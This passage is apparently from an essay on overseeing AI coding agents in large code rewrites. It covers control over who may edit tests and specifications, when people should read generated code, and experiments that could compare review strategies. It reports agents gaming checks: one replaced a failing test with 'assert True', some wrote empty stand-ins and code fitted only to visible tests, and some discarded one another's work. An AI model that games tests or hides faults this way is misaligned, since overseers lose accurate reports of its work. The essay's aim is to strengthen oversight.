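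The agent also had to make decisions that the request did not specify, such as the order of steps when a user reopens a panel. The program has to set up the panel, replay the earlier text and add new text as it arrives. In an online discussion of *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, a reader asked how Abenhaïm knew that the agent had chosen correctly. He replied, "I don't," and added that the task was too complicated for him.

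The case shows that an agent can complete a change of this size without human code review and produce a program that works in ordinary use. It doesn't show how often this would succeed, or whether the 31 checking sessions were more useful than five would have been. Nobody tried the same task another way, and the person who judged the result had built the agent and sells it. Abenhaïm states these limits and has published more than 1,500 pages of session logs and specification. He suggests that an independent person repeat the protocol on a public codebase.

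### Who may change the specification

An agent that is allowed to edit its own specification or tests can make any program satisfy them. Sonnet, for example, replaced a failing test with "assert True". The only remaining limit on such an agent is its own tendency to leave the requirements intact.

Telling an agent not to edit something is weaker than preventing the edit. During the Bun port, agents sharing one copy of the code ran commands that hid or discarded one another's work. Sumner told them never to use those commands, and the port went ahead. But some of Bun's tests used up the machine's memory and network connections. Sumner writes that this work "needed stronger isolation than 'please'", and the operating system then enforced the limits. A team can protect its tests similarly by running them from a copy that the agent can't write to. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the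 Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) describes keeping the system that verifies changes separate from the agent that makes them.

Somebody still has to be able to change the tests, because some of them are wrong or out of date. One of Bun's tests gave a parser 25,000 levels of nested data and expected it to report an error instead of crashing. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the data and failed the test. An agent that could not edit the test might have added a pointless limit to the parser to make it pass, and one that could edit it freely might have removed the check. A person can see that the test is there to prevent crashes, and make the nesting deeper. Sumner reports that no test was skipped or deleted, but that claim doesn't cover tests that were edited.

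A reasonable rule is to let the agent add tests freely but require a person to approve any change to an existing one. As long as new tests can't interfere with the old ones, they can only narrow the set of programs that pass, though they may turn an accidental detail into a requirement.

Under Abenhaïm's protocol, the same agent wrote the specification and the code, but at different times. It could revise the specification until the freeze, and after that it corrected the code to fit the specification. This prevents an agent from loosening a requirement that turns out to be hard to meet, but not from writing a loose requirement in the first place. The human check for loose requirements was light, because the protocol has the operator skim the specification.

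Separate permissions let somebody see every weakening of the specification. They don't add missing requirements or stop an agent from writing code that works only for the visible tests, as happened in SpecBench. Their usefulness also depends on who approves the changes. Sumner and Abenhaïm each wanted the change, ran the agents and decided whether the result was good enough. Somebody whose software depends on the program would have more reason to look for what the rewrite had lost.

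### Whether people still need to read the code

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes stages of automation in which people gradually stop reviewing code. At the third stage, a team that finds a fault asks what information the model lacked and how to supply it next time, and no longer asks whether anyone read the code. Cherny says Anthropic is at this stage and moving towards the fourth, which he has reached himself. He relies on automated review and on sandboxes that limit what an agent can affect, and advises teams to confirm that these work before going further.

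Sumner's port illustrates the method. After finding the empty stand-ins, Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions instead of repairing the functions by hand, so one new rule covered every file. Sumner still compared much of the Zig and Rust code side by side. Some readers took an earlier essay by Majors as advice to drop code review now, but Majors (2026) denies this in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*.

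Chlipala proposes keeping a formal specification as the lasting product and having tools regenerate all the code from it whenever a requirement changes or somebody finds a faster algorithm. Nobody would need to read the generated code, because a proof would show that it meets the specification.

Chlipala thinks that specifications in ordinary language can't support this, even in a strict template. One template would have a vending machine dispense a product "WHEN payment equal to the cost of X is inserted". "WHEN" has a fixed meaning, but the rest is ordinary English, and it is debatable whether a customer who pays two dollars for a $1.50 drink has inserted the cost. People have to catch such problems each time a tool turns the text into something more precise, which would slow every regeneration. He accepts that outside security-critical software, an AI checker that is usually right may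 be good enough.

One reason for people to read the code is that a specification leaves some decisions to judgement. It may require a secure, fast and reliable service, but these aims conflict, and the conflicts become clear only in the details of a design. Programmers also discover requirements as they work, such as how to handle unexpected data. Repeated automatic checks therefore can't fully replace human judgement about whether the finished code does what people meant.

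Repeating the checks does not solve this, because they keep missing the same faults. Suppose a program has v faults that the checks can detect and h that they can't, and each round removes a fraction d of the detectable ones. After k rounds, the number left is

h + v(1 − d)ᵏ

Suppose a program has 80 detectable faults and 20 undetectable ones, and each round removes half of the remaining detectable faults. After ten rounds, about 20.1 faults remain. The next round will probably find nothing, and somebody watching the results would conclude that the program was finished.

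In research code, people's expectations make this worse. Suppose an agent writes the program that scores several methods for making AI systems safer, and a bug inflates one method's score. The tests pass because they check only that data moves through the program correctly. Researchers tend to investigate disappointing scores and accept pleasing ones, so the errors that survive mostly favour the result they hoped for. If a company then releases an AI system because of that result, the bug may go unnoticed until it has caused harm.

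Reading the code has limits too. A comment beside the placeholder in Bun's file-name code marked it as temporary, so an attentive reader or a simple search for such comments could have found it. The check that disappeared from release builds is much harder to spot, because the Zig and Rust lines look almost identical. Both faults got past two AI reviewers. There is also too much code to read. Abenhaïm cites a review of research in which AI-assisted teams produced more pull requests, review times rose by up to 91%, and overall delivery did not improve.

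Much of this dispute is therefore about which code people should read. If a tool only displays text in a panel, users will notice most faults and the damage will be small, so time is probably better spent on tests and specifications than on reading the code. An expert should read code that handles passwords or payments, or that is used to judge whether an AI system is safe to release, because its faults can stay hidden until they do serious damage.

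### Evidence that would settle it

The rewrites themselves can't show what human review adds, because each used one arrangement and had no comparison group. A useful experiment would take changes by the same agent with the same starting tests, and assign them at random to groups that differ in how people spend their time:

- nobody reads the code, and only tests and AI reviewers check it
- people read the code
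- people spend the same number of hours improving the specification and tests instead

The measure would be the number of serious faults found in real use over the next six months or so, recorded by somebody who doesn't know which group a change belonged to. The last two groups need equal hours because showing only that reading beats doing nothing would not answer Cherny, who would spend the time on better context and checks.

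Such an experiment has to be large. If 2% of changes that nobody reads cause a serious fault, and 1% of changes that someone reads do, each group needs about 2,300 changes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large company could collect that many changes, but not from a single rewrite.

Researchers could get a faster answer by planting known faults in agents' code, including some that no test covers, and counting how many each arrangement catches. Cherny's position would gain support if better specifications and checks caught as many faults as readers did in the same time. If readers kept finding faults that every automatic check missed, that would favour reading. The results would depend on the faults chosen, so researchers should take them from real failures, such as Bun's 19 regressions.

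Chlipala's proposal needs a different measurement, because any remaining faults would lie in the specification or outside the proof. A team could regenerate an ordinary business application from a formal specification several times, record every user complaint, and count how many came from omissions or errors in the specification. The team would also have to record how long people spent writing the specification, because that work replaces reading code.
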